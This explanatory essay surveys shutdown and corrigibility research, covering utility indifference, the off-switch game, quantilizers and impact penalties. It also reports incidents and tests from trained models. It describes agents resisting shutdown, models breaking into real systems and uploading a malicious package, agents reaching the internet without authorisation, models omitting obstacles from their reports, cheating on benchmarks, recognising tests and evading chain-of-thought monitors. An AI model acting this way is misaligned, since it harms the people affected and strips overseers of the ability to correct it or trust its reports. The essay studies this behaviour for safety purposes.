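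A fixed reward for shutting down almost never works. Suppose an agent expects to score 10 from normal work, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its programmers will press the button. By deceiving them, at a cost of 1 point from its work, it could lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90. Its expected scores would be:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
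|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 11.1 | 27.9 |

The agent resists shutdown if the reward for it is too low, and if the reward is too high, it tries to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something harmful so that the programmers press the button. The agent leaves the button alone when the reward is about what it expects from carrying on, but that expectation changes with its abilities. If it became capable enough to expect 100 from normal work, a reward of 10 would be too low.

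### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A superintelligent AI would only have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which Armstrong thought would be only slightly harder for it. He instead proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation.

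In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the compensation for shutting down adjusts itself:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here a is the agent's first action and E means the expected value. The term f(a) compensates the agent for a press by adding the score it would have expected from carrying on and subtracting the score it expects from shutting down. If it expects 10 from working and 2 from shutting down, f(a) is 8, and its expected score is 10 whether or not someone presses the button. If the score it expects from working rises to 100, f(a) rises to 98. The agent therefore has no reason to spend resources on changing the chance of a press. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent can no longer alter f(a), so it takes the action that scores highest under U_S, which is to shut down.

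In this model, a jump in capability doesn't give the agent a reason to fight over the button. However, it also has no reason to make sure its successors obey the button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent is about to write the software for heavy machinery on a construction project. It could make the machines halt when someone presses the button, but this would take a little extra work. With invented numbers, its options are:

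| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Compensation, f(a) | 99 | 1,000,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent builds machines that ignore the button. U_S includes an enormous penalty for this, but the compensation cancels it. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the penalty. Until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues U_N and is certain that nobody ever will, so it has no reason to build machines that obey the button.

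This is especially serious for an agent that designs its successor, because the button would stop the original but not the successor. A more capable agent is likely to build more systems, so the button would control a smaller share of what is running.

The same false certainty creates another problem, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula gives it 10 and it builds the arm. It might similarly stake everything on a one-in-a-million gamble and arrange to be shut down if it loses. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news so that its programmers would press the button.

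Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about consequences might fix this second problem, but they consider the failure to build corrigible successors harder to fix. Developers can't simply require an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else, because it might then use vast resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extended indifference to an agent that runs for a long time. People can upload a new reward function through a terminal, and a balancing term compensates the agent for the change. Holtman tested this in a simulated car factory that can make ten cars at each step. At first the agent scores 2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. After six steps, people decide that they prefer electric cars and upload a function that scores petrol cars at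 −2. But the agent can delay the upload by L steps if it makes only nine petrol cars and spends the rest of its resources on lobbying.

L measures the agent's power to influence people. Each round of lobbying loses the agent 2 points, and each step of delay gains it 10, because it scores 20 for petrol cars instead of 10 for electric ones. If later points count as much as earlier ones, lobbying can raise its total score only when L exceeds 0.2. An agent without the balancing term would therefore not lobby below that level but would start somewhere above it. With enough influence, it could prevent the upload. In Holtman's simulations, the agent with the balancing term did no lobbying at any value of L.

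That agent would also let people change their minds and go back to petrol cars, even if this made global warming worse, because it leaves them in control. Holtman lists several ways the design could still fail. For instance, the agent might take the terminal apart for spare parts, fail to protect it from an attacker, or build other agents that have no stop button.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has an incentive to keep its off switch. Its goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is, so it treats her decision to switch it off as evidence about what is best. It can carry out its plan immediately, propose the plan and wait for her response, or switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.

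For example, the robot might think its plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 units to the human and a 30 per cent chance of doing 20 units of damage. Acting immediately is worth 1 unit on average. If the human can tell which case it is, she will stop the plan when it is harmful, so waiting for her decision is worth 7 on average. With a perfectly rational human, the robot never loses by waiting, however confident it is.

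Real people make mistakes. If she sometimes blocks a good plan or allows a bad one, the robot has to weigh her errors against its own. With the same payoffs, the results are:

| Robot's confidence that its plan is good | Highest human error rate at which it still waits |
|---|---|
| 70% | 46% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

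advantage of waiting = σ²s − |μ|p

Here s measures how strongly the human's decisions respond to the plan's real value, and p is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes certain, σ shrinks to zero, and only the loss from her mistakes remains.

A jump in knowledge can therefore end the robot's deference, even though its goal hasn't changed. If the robot really does know better, this may do little harm. For example, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the robot might be confidently wrong. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose designers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting to be able to correct it by saying they are dissatisfied. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist if anyone tried to turn it off to stop it drugging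 people.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. They can't remove the uncertainty either. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human has limited rationality, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

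The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more for itself, and then decide whether to go ahead. A more capable robot would probably have more sources.

### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an agent that has no preference about how long it runs. This differs from ordinary indifference, which a small bonus can end. If someone values a walk and a film exactly equally, adding a free coffee to the film should make them choose the film. Many people who can't decide between the two would still be undecided after the coffee was added, though they would rather have the film with coffee than without it. Their preferences are incomplete, because no single scale ranks all the options.

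Thornley's agent has preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are. One might expect it to choose at random whether to resist shutdown. But a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so each of its options gives some chance to every length. Suppose it can either allow a shutdown or resist it at a small cost to its work:

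| | Chance that it stops after day 1 | Output in that case | Chance that it stops after day 2 | Output in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 5 | 10% | 9 |
| Resist | 10% | 4 | 90% | 8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting raises its average output from 5.4 to 7.6. Thornley's agent compares the outputs for each length separately. It allows shutdown because doing so yields 5 instead of 4 for one length and 9 instead of 8 for the other. A more capable agent might lose less output by resisting and be more likely to succeed, but it would still allow shutdown provided that resisting reduced its output for at least one length and increased it for none.

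The exceptions are cases where that condition fails. The agent might build a factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. It might also take its survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect higher output in that case. A successor might also lack the agent's incomplete preferences. An exact copy would have them, but a better successor may need new training, which might not reproduce them.

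In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game longer. They learned to choose almost evenly between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. If a short game offered one coin and a long one offered 100, an agent that chose each equally often would collect about 50 on average, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. Both would be perfectly useful by Cullen and colleagues' measure, which compares each agent only with the best possible result for the length it chose. But people often want a system to keep working.

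Thorstad also doubts that anyone has shown the shutdown problem to be hard in the cases that matter most, where an AI would cause a catastrophe by continuing to run. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when he tells it to. He accepts that the dog doesn't always do what he wants, but says it will not eat him. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running and still stop on request, either because it cares what people want or because an urgent request is evidence of danger.

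This is a fair criticism of arguments that move directly from a general preference for survival to a refusal to stop. But an agent that stops because it takes the request as evidence is much like the robot in the off-switch game, and may stop deferring once it is confident enough. If it stops because it cares about people's wishes, its developers have to know that it will still care when it is much more capable. *ShutdownMod* (2026) studies what trained agents do by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of their work.

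### Pausing at unapproved gains

A shutdown button is useful only if somebody presses it in time, and people may be too slow if the agent gains power quickly. Arbital suggests that the agent itself should detect new capabilities and pause until its operators approve their use. An agent that suddenly gained enormous power might have no safe way to use it, but it could at least notice that "Something weird just happened!" and suspend itself.

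This design requires a definition of a capability gain, but not a forecast of how fast capability can rise. It is difficult to find a definition that is neither too strict nor too loose. An agent learns things whenever it works, so if every new fact counted as a gain, it would pause too often to finish anything. If only gains of more than 5 per cent on some test counted, 20 successive gains of 4 per cent would more than double its score without a pause. The agent should therefore compare itself with the last version its operators approved, not with the version before the latest change.

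An overall score can hide a jump in one ability, so the operators could track 1,000 abilities separately. But if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off a false alarm on any day, the agent would pause on about 63 per cent of days. Operators who kept finding nothing wrong would probably start clearing alarms without reading them.

An agent can become more capable without any change to its code, for example if someone gives it a password or if computing power becomes cheap enough for it to run 100 copies of itself. It can also become more capable by combining abilities that the operators approved separately. Writing convincing emails and finding out who runs a power station may each be harmless, but together they could give the agent a way into the power station.

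Pausing over a new ability would delay an agent's progress on most objectives. An agent that wanted to avoid delays would have a reason to classify the ability as a variation on an old one, and a more capable agent would argue this more convincingly. The agent therefore has to be corrigible already, or it will treat the pause as another safeguard to get around.

### The incentive to self-improve

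Pausing matters partly because most goals give an agent a reason to seek new abilities. Suppose an agent has 100 days to do some work and could spend the first ten making itself twice as fast. It would then get through 180 days' worth, whether the work was treating patients or making paperclips. With less than 20 days, it would get more done by starting work immediately. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, lists improved cognitive ability among the things that help with most objectives, along with more resources and protection from being destroyed or redirected.

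Critics accept that such incentives can exist but question how much can be inferred from the share of possible goals that would produce them. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued that agents would tend to seek power under most ways of rearranging what they value. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that this is little evidence of how any particular agent will behave, and that feasible technical solutions might remove the danger. Thorstad similarly objects to a later theorem, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. People do not learn values this way, since someone who has never come across an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it. Training could likewise produce an agent with little interest in improving itself, but developers would need evidence that it had done so.

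Developers could instead forbid self-improvement. An agent that may not edit its own code could still write a separate program to do its thinking, rent more computers, or persuade an engineer that it needs an upgrade. They could ban each of these too, but the agent would still benefit from any other method with the same effect.

Removing the incentive would make the list unnecessary, because the agent would gain nothing by looking for gaps in it. Nobody knows how to do this without damaging the agent's interest in its work. Being faster helps the agent do that work, so designers would have to make it care about the result but ignore one of the most effective ways of getting it. Taylor and colleagues hope that a solution to the shutdown problem might generalise to make an agent indifferent to how much computing power it has. That indifference would need to extend to the helpers the agent builds,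 which the existing version fails to do.

A company that uses an AI agent to build better AI can't forbid it from improving AI, because that is the agent's job. The company needs an agent that makes the changes people have asked for and has no reason to make others.

### Conservative planning and impact penalties

Even if an agent can't avoid becoming more capable, its designers can restrict which plans it considers acceptable. Conservative planning replaces a list of forbidden plans with a narrow range of approved ones. If the operators have approved 200 safe plans, a more capable version of the agent that can think of a million will still choose from those 200.

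An agent has to generalise from approved plans, because one that could only repeat them exactly would be of little use. To show why this is difficult, Taylor and colleagues describe an AI that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples. If its concept of a screwdriver is too simple, it may make tiny ones because they are cheaper. If its concept is too strict, it may refuse to make any, because no new screwdriver exactly matches an example. The agent needs a concept somewhere in between, and nobody has defined it precisely. A more capable agent would also be better at finding odd objects that count as screwdrivers only because of a flaw in the concept.

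Operators also have to approve whole plans, not just individual steps, because some sequences of approved actions might be harmful. Fifty approved actions can form almost 10¹⁷ sequences of ten, too many for anyone to check.

An impact penalty allows unfamiliar plans but charges the agent for changing the world too much. In one version that Taylor and colleagues discuss, the agent predicts a few important features of the world if it carries out its plan, and the same features if it does nothing. Its score is then

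task score − w × difference between the two predictions

where w sets how heavily impact counts. If the task is to build a house for a homeless family, the penalty should stop the agent from tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials.

It also discourages effects that people want. Suppose the house is worth 100 points, building it counts as 10 points of impact, and the change in the family's life over the following years counts as 40. With w set to 1, the agent scores 50 if it builds the house and lets the family move in, but 90 if it builds the house and keeps them out.

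Exempting everything that results from achieving the agent's goal from an impact penalty would also exempt some harmful effects. If an agent builds a house for a family, the exemption would cover the family having somewhere to live, but also the house collapsing because of a bad design. For a goal such as curing cancer, the intended effects are so large that a penalty small enough to permit them might also permit other enormous effects.

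A jump in capability helps the agent predict its side effects more accurately, but it also gives the agent more ways to reduce the penalty by lowering its measured impact without lowering its real impact. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that uses everything at its disposal to discreetly stop bystanders from noticing what it does.

### Quantilizers

A limit on the optimisation itself would avoid that problem, but telling the agent to accept any result that is good enough doesn't set such a limit. An agent that needs a 99.9 per cent chance of making 1,234,567 paperclips might first consider making as many as physically possible, find that this meets the target, and choose that plan without looking for another.

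Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It starts with a distribution of actions that its developers trust, such as the things a human employee might do if given the same task. It ranks these actions by how well it expects them to work, then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities the same. If an action has probability γ(a) in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's probability of choosing it is at most γ(a)/q. Adding up the possible harms gives

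expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

as long as no action counts as negative harm. If the agent picks from the top 1 per cent, q is 0.01 and the expected harm rises by a factor of at most 100.

For example, suppose one of a million equally likely plans is a catastrophe. The top 1 per cent contains 10,000 plans. Even if the catastrophe is among them, the quantilizer has only a one-in-10,000 chance of picking it, whereas a maximiser that ranked it first would pick it every time. A more capable quantilizer would rank the plans differently, but its chance of picking the catastrophe would still be at most one in 10,000.

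| Fraction it picks from | Largest increase in harm | A one-in-a-million catastrophe becomes at most |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10 times | one in 100,000 |
| Top 1% | 100 times | one in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% | 10,000 times | one in 100 |
| Top 0.0001% | 1,000,000 times | certain |

This is the clearest case of a guarantee that still holds after a jump in capability, but it applies to a single choice. An agent that made one choice a minute, each with an independent one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe, would make 10,000 choices in about a week and have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in that time.

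The risk grows when the choices are steps in a longer plan. Each step can make a harmful sequence 100 times as likely, so ten steps can multiply its probability by 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, up to the limit of certainty. Designers can avoid this by having the agent choose a whole plan at once, so that the factor of 100 applies only once. The agent then can't adjust the plan to events unless the plan already includes responses to them, and the trusted distribution has to contain complete plans worth following.

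The bound also depends on how often actions drawn from that distribution are catastrophic. If the true rate is one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the quantilizer's risk could be as high as 10 per cent. At one in a hundred, the bound guarantees nothing. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million, developers would need about three million sample actions without a catastrophe, and they would have to be able to recognise a catastrophic action.

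The bound also limits benefits. If only one in a billion of the trusted actions would cure a disease, picking from the top 1 per cent raises the chance of a cure to at most one in ten million. Taylor and colleagues think the main problem with quantilizers is that it is hard to find a distribution in which a random action is safe but a random action from the top 1 per cent will probably solve the task.

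If developers of self-improving AI used each agent's choices as the trusted distribution for the next, the factor of 100 would apply again in every generation. A one-in-a-million risk could become one in 10,000, then one in 100, and the third generation would have no guarantee. Developers might be tempted to do this because each agent's choices would contain better plans than the distribution it started from.

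### A system that only answers questions

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories about the world and use them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. For example, it might give one theory a probability of 80 per cent and a rival 20 per cent. If the answer had a 90 per cent chance of being correct under the first theory and a 10 per cent chance under the second, the system's estimate would be 74 per cent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The system wouldn't be an agent, because it would have no lasting goals and wouldn't choose actions for their effects.

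A jump in capability should then only make the agent's estimates more accurate. The agent would have no objective for a shutdown to interfere with, so its developers wouldn't need to compensate it for being shut down.

Critics object that people could easily turn such a system into an agent. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone always plays its highest-rated move. Similarly, someone could ask the Scientist AI which code would make a robot most likely to achieve a goal, install that code, and ask again after seeing what happened. A system that can explain the world might also form theories about itself and how people will use its answers, and some predictions come true because people act on them.

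The reply is that a player built from an honest move-rater still differs from a system trained to win. The rater gives answers because they are true, so if people decided to ignore its advice, it wouldn't distort its answers to change their minds. Training also affects whether a system becomes an agent. Rewarding it over several years for a company's share price would almost certainly produce an agent, while rewarding accurate answers to separate questions makes one less likely, though it may still appear by accident.

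That is a reason to prefer the question-answering system, but what people build from it won't necessarily be safe. A company could ask it which of 1,000 changes would most improve the system's next version, have a script apply the top answer, and repeat this every night. Although the system would only answer questions and the script would only copy code, together they would form a self-improving agent that chose changes for their effect on capability.

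## Whether trained models stay trustworthy as they grow more capable

A script that applies the top answer every night follows a rule that somebody wrote, but the models that companies now use to improve AI are trained. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it on examples of good behaviour and on tasks that a program or another model scores. Each step adjusts the weights towards whatever produced the better result. No line of code states the finished model's objective, and nobody can yet work it out from the weights.

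Designs for idealised agents don't transfer directly to trained models. Utility indifference, for example, works by modifying a utility function, and a trained model has none to modify. Developers can reward a model for stopping when someone tells it to, but the training covers only the situations they tried. The model may have learned to stop whenever it is told to, or only when the request resembles those in training.

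You also can't tell from a high score why the model got it. Suppose two models each solve 95 out of 100 security exercises. One checks that it has permission to attack each target. The other never checks, because during training it was allowed to attack every target it could reach. Both get the same reward, and they behave differently only when someone connects them to a target they aren't allowed to attack.

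The evidence about trained models comes from how they behaved in tests and in real use, and how their behavior changed from one model to the next.

### Repairing faults that have a benchmark

The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment in which AI agents worked on repairing faulty models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small models, with about two to seven billion weights. The faults included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

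Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one chip, and got a score. It then looked at the other agents' results and tried again. The rules forbade agents to copy behaviour from themselves or from any stronger model. A method failed outright if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

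The score measured how much of the gap between the model's original behaviour and perfect behaviour a method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, so a method had to help on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth would score zero, whereas its ordinary average would be 60 per cent.

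The agents found methods that worked for each of the ten faults. The top method for each fault also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers.

That comparison favors the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best would look about 13 points better than it really was. Such noise can't explain a 65-point difference, but the agents' chance to learn from each result might explain a lot of it. That chance is also a real advantage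 of using agents, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150.

The transfer to larger models matters most here, because developers would otherwise have to find a new repair for every model. But the larger model was still small, at 4.7 times the size of a very small one. Chen and colleagues also ran teams of 12 agents for a week on each of two bigger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion weights, and these teams reduced all ten faults together. In an early trial, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the unfinished version's alignment scores came close to those of Anthropic's released version, though only on the same ten faults.

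All ten faults were measurable before the work began. Chen and colleagues cite this as one reason the work was fairly safe to automate, because a fixed test, rather than fallible human judgement, determined whether a repair had worked. Studying only measurable faults also limits what the result can show. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their methods did not generalise, and there is no benchmark for a fault that nobody has described. Conitzer calls relying on automated alignment research for safety a "Hail Mary". He points out that leading models have shown several new kinds of failure in the past two years, and he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated them.

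### Faults that the tests missed

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they were using was part of a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository where most Python programmers get their software, and fifteen outside systems installed it.

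Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5's stated belief was driving its actions by restarting it from points partway through the transcript with the evidence changed. When the new evidence made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission. When Anthropic added clues that it did not have permission, the model went ahead much less often.

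Anthropic identifies two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both. For example, in a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices after describing price-fixing as unethical. The open connection changed the context and created new opportunities for these existing faults to appear.

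Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of anything so severe. None of them had included a security exercise that contained mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such exercises, along with checks for whether models publish harmful material in public software repositories. The new tests should catch a repeat of the same failure, but Anthropic expects other gaps to remain.

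In these incidents, the models never departed from the exercise they had been given, never tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct an attack.

Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The next models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, even though Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Anthropic did not find a single cause for the original fault, but adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. These results are evidence against the idea that a model's dispositions must get worse as it becomes more capable. A rate of 30 per cent would still be far too high for an agent with access to real targets.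 Anthropic also cautions that the models acted only after writing that the situation was simulated, which was true this time.

*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 1,200 internal OpenAI agents reached the internet without authorisation in July 2026, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. In late September, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

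That decision supports both sides. OpenAI found the problem before release and cancelled the release, which is how testing each model is supposed to work. But the problem was in a newer model and concerned one of the most basic things people need from an agent, so reliability had not improved with capability. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. It had also paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. In Arbital's terms, that restriction opposes the models rather than directing them.

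### What the system cards report

A system card is a company's report on its tests of a new model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic had previously rated it "very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. It kept the rating at "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later and for Mythos 5.2 in November.

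The detailed safety results for Opus 5.5 are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model resists instructions an attacker has hidden in the material it reads at least as well as Opus 5. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. A more capable model can therefore be safer than its predecessor in one respect and less safe in another, which a single score would not show.

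OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the challenge rises with capability and he expects the tests to become more misleading. His first reason is persuasive. If an agent exceeds its authority in one task in 10,000, and its successor does so at the same rate but takes on ten times as many tasks, there will be ten times as many incidents, and each could do more damage. Whether the tests are becoming more misleading depends partly on whether the models recognise them as tests.

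### Recognising tests

OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, the earlier model was already highly aware of when it was being tested, sometimes without writing this down.

A model that can recognise tests may look safer than it is. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, but in only 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of its tests, its developers will measure a rate of 5.5 per cent. If its successor breaks the rule at the same two rates but recognises 90 per cent of its tests, they will measure 1.9 per cent. The measured rate has fallen by about two-thirds, but the rate in real situations is still 10 per cent.

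A model can also make the opposite mistake, as the Claude models did when they took the real internet for a simulation. Some of this could have been ordinary inference. If 999 out of every 1,000 such exercises are simulated, and the model sees evidence that is 100 times as likely in a real environment, the probability that the environment is real rises to only about 9 per cent. Anthropic thinks inference doesn't fully explain the mistake. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, they were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. But those copies had not seen the instructions that called the exercise a simulation, so they had less reason to think it was one.

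Even sound reasoning would not have excused what the model did next, because a 9 per cent chance of attacking a real company is a good reason to stop.

Developers also rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Monitorability is how well a person or another AI can tell what the model is really doing from that reasoning and from its actions. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but Mowshowitz expects monitoring of the reasoning to lose its value in the cases that matter most.

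OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates monitorability in ordinary conditions from monitorability in adversarial ones. A decline in adversarial monitorability does not mean that a model misleads anyone in its everyday work, but it does remove a reason for confidence. As long as models were bad at producing misleading reasoning, people could trust a clean chain of thought without knowing anything about the model's disposition.

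Monitoring can also fail when a model sincerely convinces itself of something untrue. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors of written reasoning would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour, though.

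### How small faults can build up over rounds

All these tests examine one model at a time. In recursive self-improvement, a fault in one system can also affect its successors. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* explains this with three ideas from biology. Proposed changes introduce variation, an evaluator selects which to keep, and later versions inherit the result.

Suppose two coding agents each finish a task by getting around a permission check. The first keeps no record of the workaround. The second saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score and uses it again, and developers later train a new model on records of that agent's work. The new model picks up the habit, and deleting the saved skill would not remove it.

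The effect of selection is a simple difference:

selection shift = average risk of the accepted changes − average risk of the proposed changes

In the survey's illustration, one proposed change leads to harmful actions 10 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time, so the average is 20 per cent. An evaluator that looks only at task performance might always prefer the second, which would raise the risk ten percentage points above that average even though nobody wanted a riskier system. To measure this effect, developers have to keep and test the changes they rejected.

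Unsafe skills can become common in an agent if they have even a small advantage over many rounds of self-improvement. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's saved skills contain an unsafe shortcut, and these are one and a half times as likely as safe ones to survive each round. After ten rounds, they would make up about 37 per cent. If a check removed half of the unsafe skills in every round, only about one in 1,800 skills would be unsafe after ten rounds. Their share would shrink as long as the check caught more than a third of them each round. But if unsafe skills become harder to recognise as the agent improves, the same check could catch less than a third, and their share would start to grow again.

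The survey reports no measurements of its own, and much of the research it draws on tests only one part of the process. In some experiments, a model picked up a trait from text that another model generated, even when the text never mentioned the trait. In others, a behaviour that researchers had planted in a model survived later safety training. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) covers more of the process. It compares five methods by which agents build skills, and checks for unsafe behaviour while the agents practise, in the skills they save, and in new sessions where they use those skills.

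The clearest count of such faults comes from work on automated alignment researchers, in which Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and found cheating in 2.4 per cent, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs. If they had instead taken the highest score from 150 attempts, and cheating always beat honest work, the chance that the winner had cheated would have been about 97 per cent.

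Even a quantilizer that picked at random from the top 1 in 150 would guarantee nothing against a fault this common.

Anthropic says the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. So far, however, biased reasoning has generally declined across its released models since the Claude 4 series, and it did not increase during the training runs Anthropic examined. But Anthropic's staff still direct this process and can remove a training environment that encourages biased reasoning. If models selected the training environments, somebody would have to build in that check and keep it out of the models' control.

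*Evolutionary Safety* recommends this too, and suggests how to check whether a repair has worked. Researchers would introduce a known fault, let the system build on it, remove the original source, and test what remains as the system continues to improve.

### Thresholds and safety cases

Nobody can yet train a model that is safe at every capability level, so companies test each new model and decide again whether it is safe enough. This practice relies on capability rising fairly smoothly with the effort put into it, an assumption that Shah and colleagues made explicit. But some of the methods companies use require more foresight than others.

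A capability threshold is a level of some dangerous ability at which a company requires stronger safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so OpenAI has increased its monitoring. Anthropic asks, among other things, whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development, and in September it found that AI had not.

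Two months later METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days afterwards and judged that it was still below the threshold. Mowshowitz says in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic could not be confident of this after METR's report, although he notes that the estimate was for a different internal model of similar ability. He seems right about the confidence, because an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as three doesn't establish that the speedup was below the threshold of two.

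Measured capability can also change quickly in biology. Graders estimated how long people would need to reproduce certain research without the model that had helped produce it: 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 and 15 for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic decided that the newer model remained below its threshold for helping to develop novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but he would like to know what number would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise.

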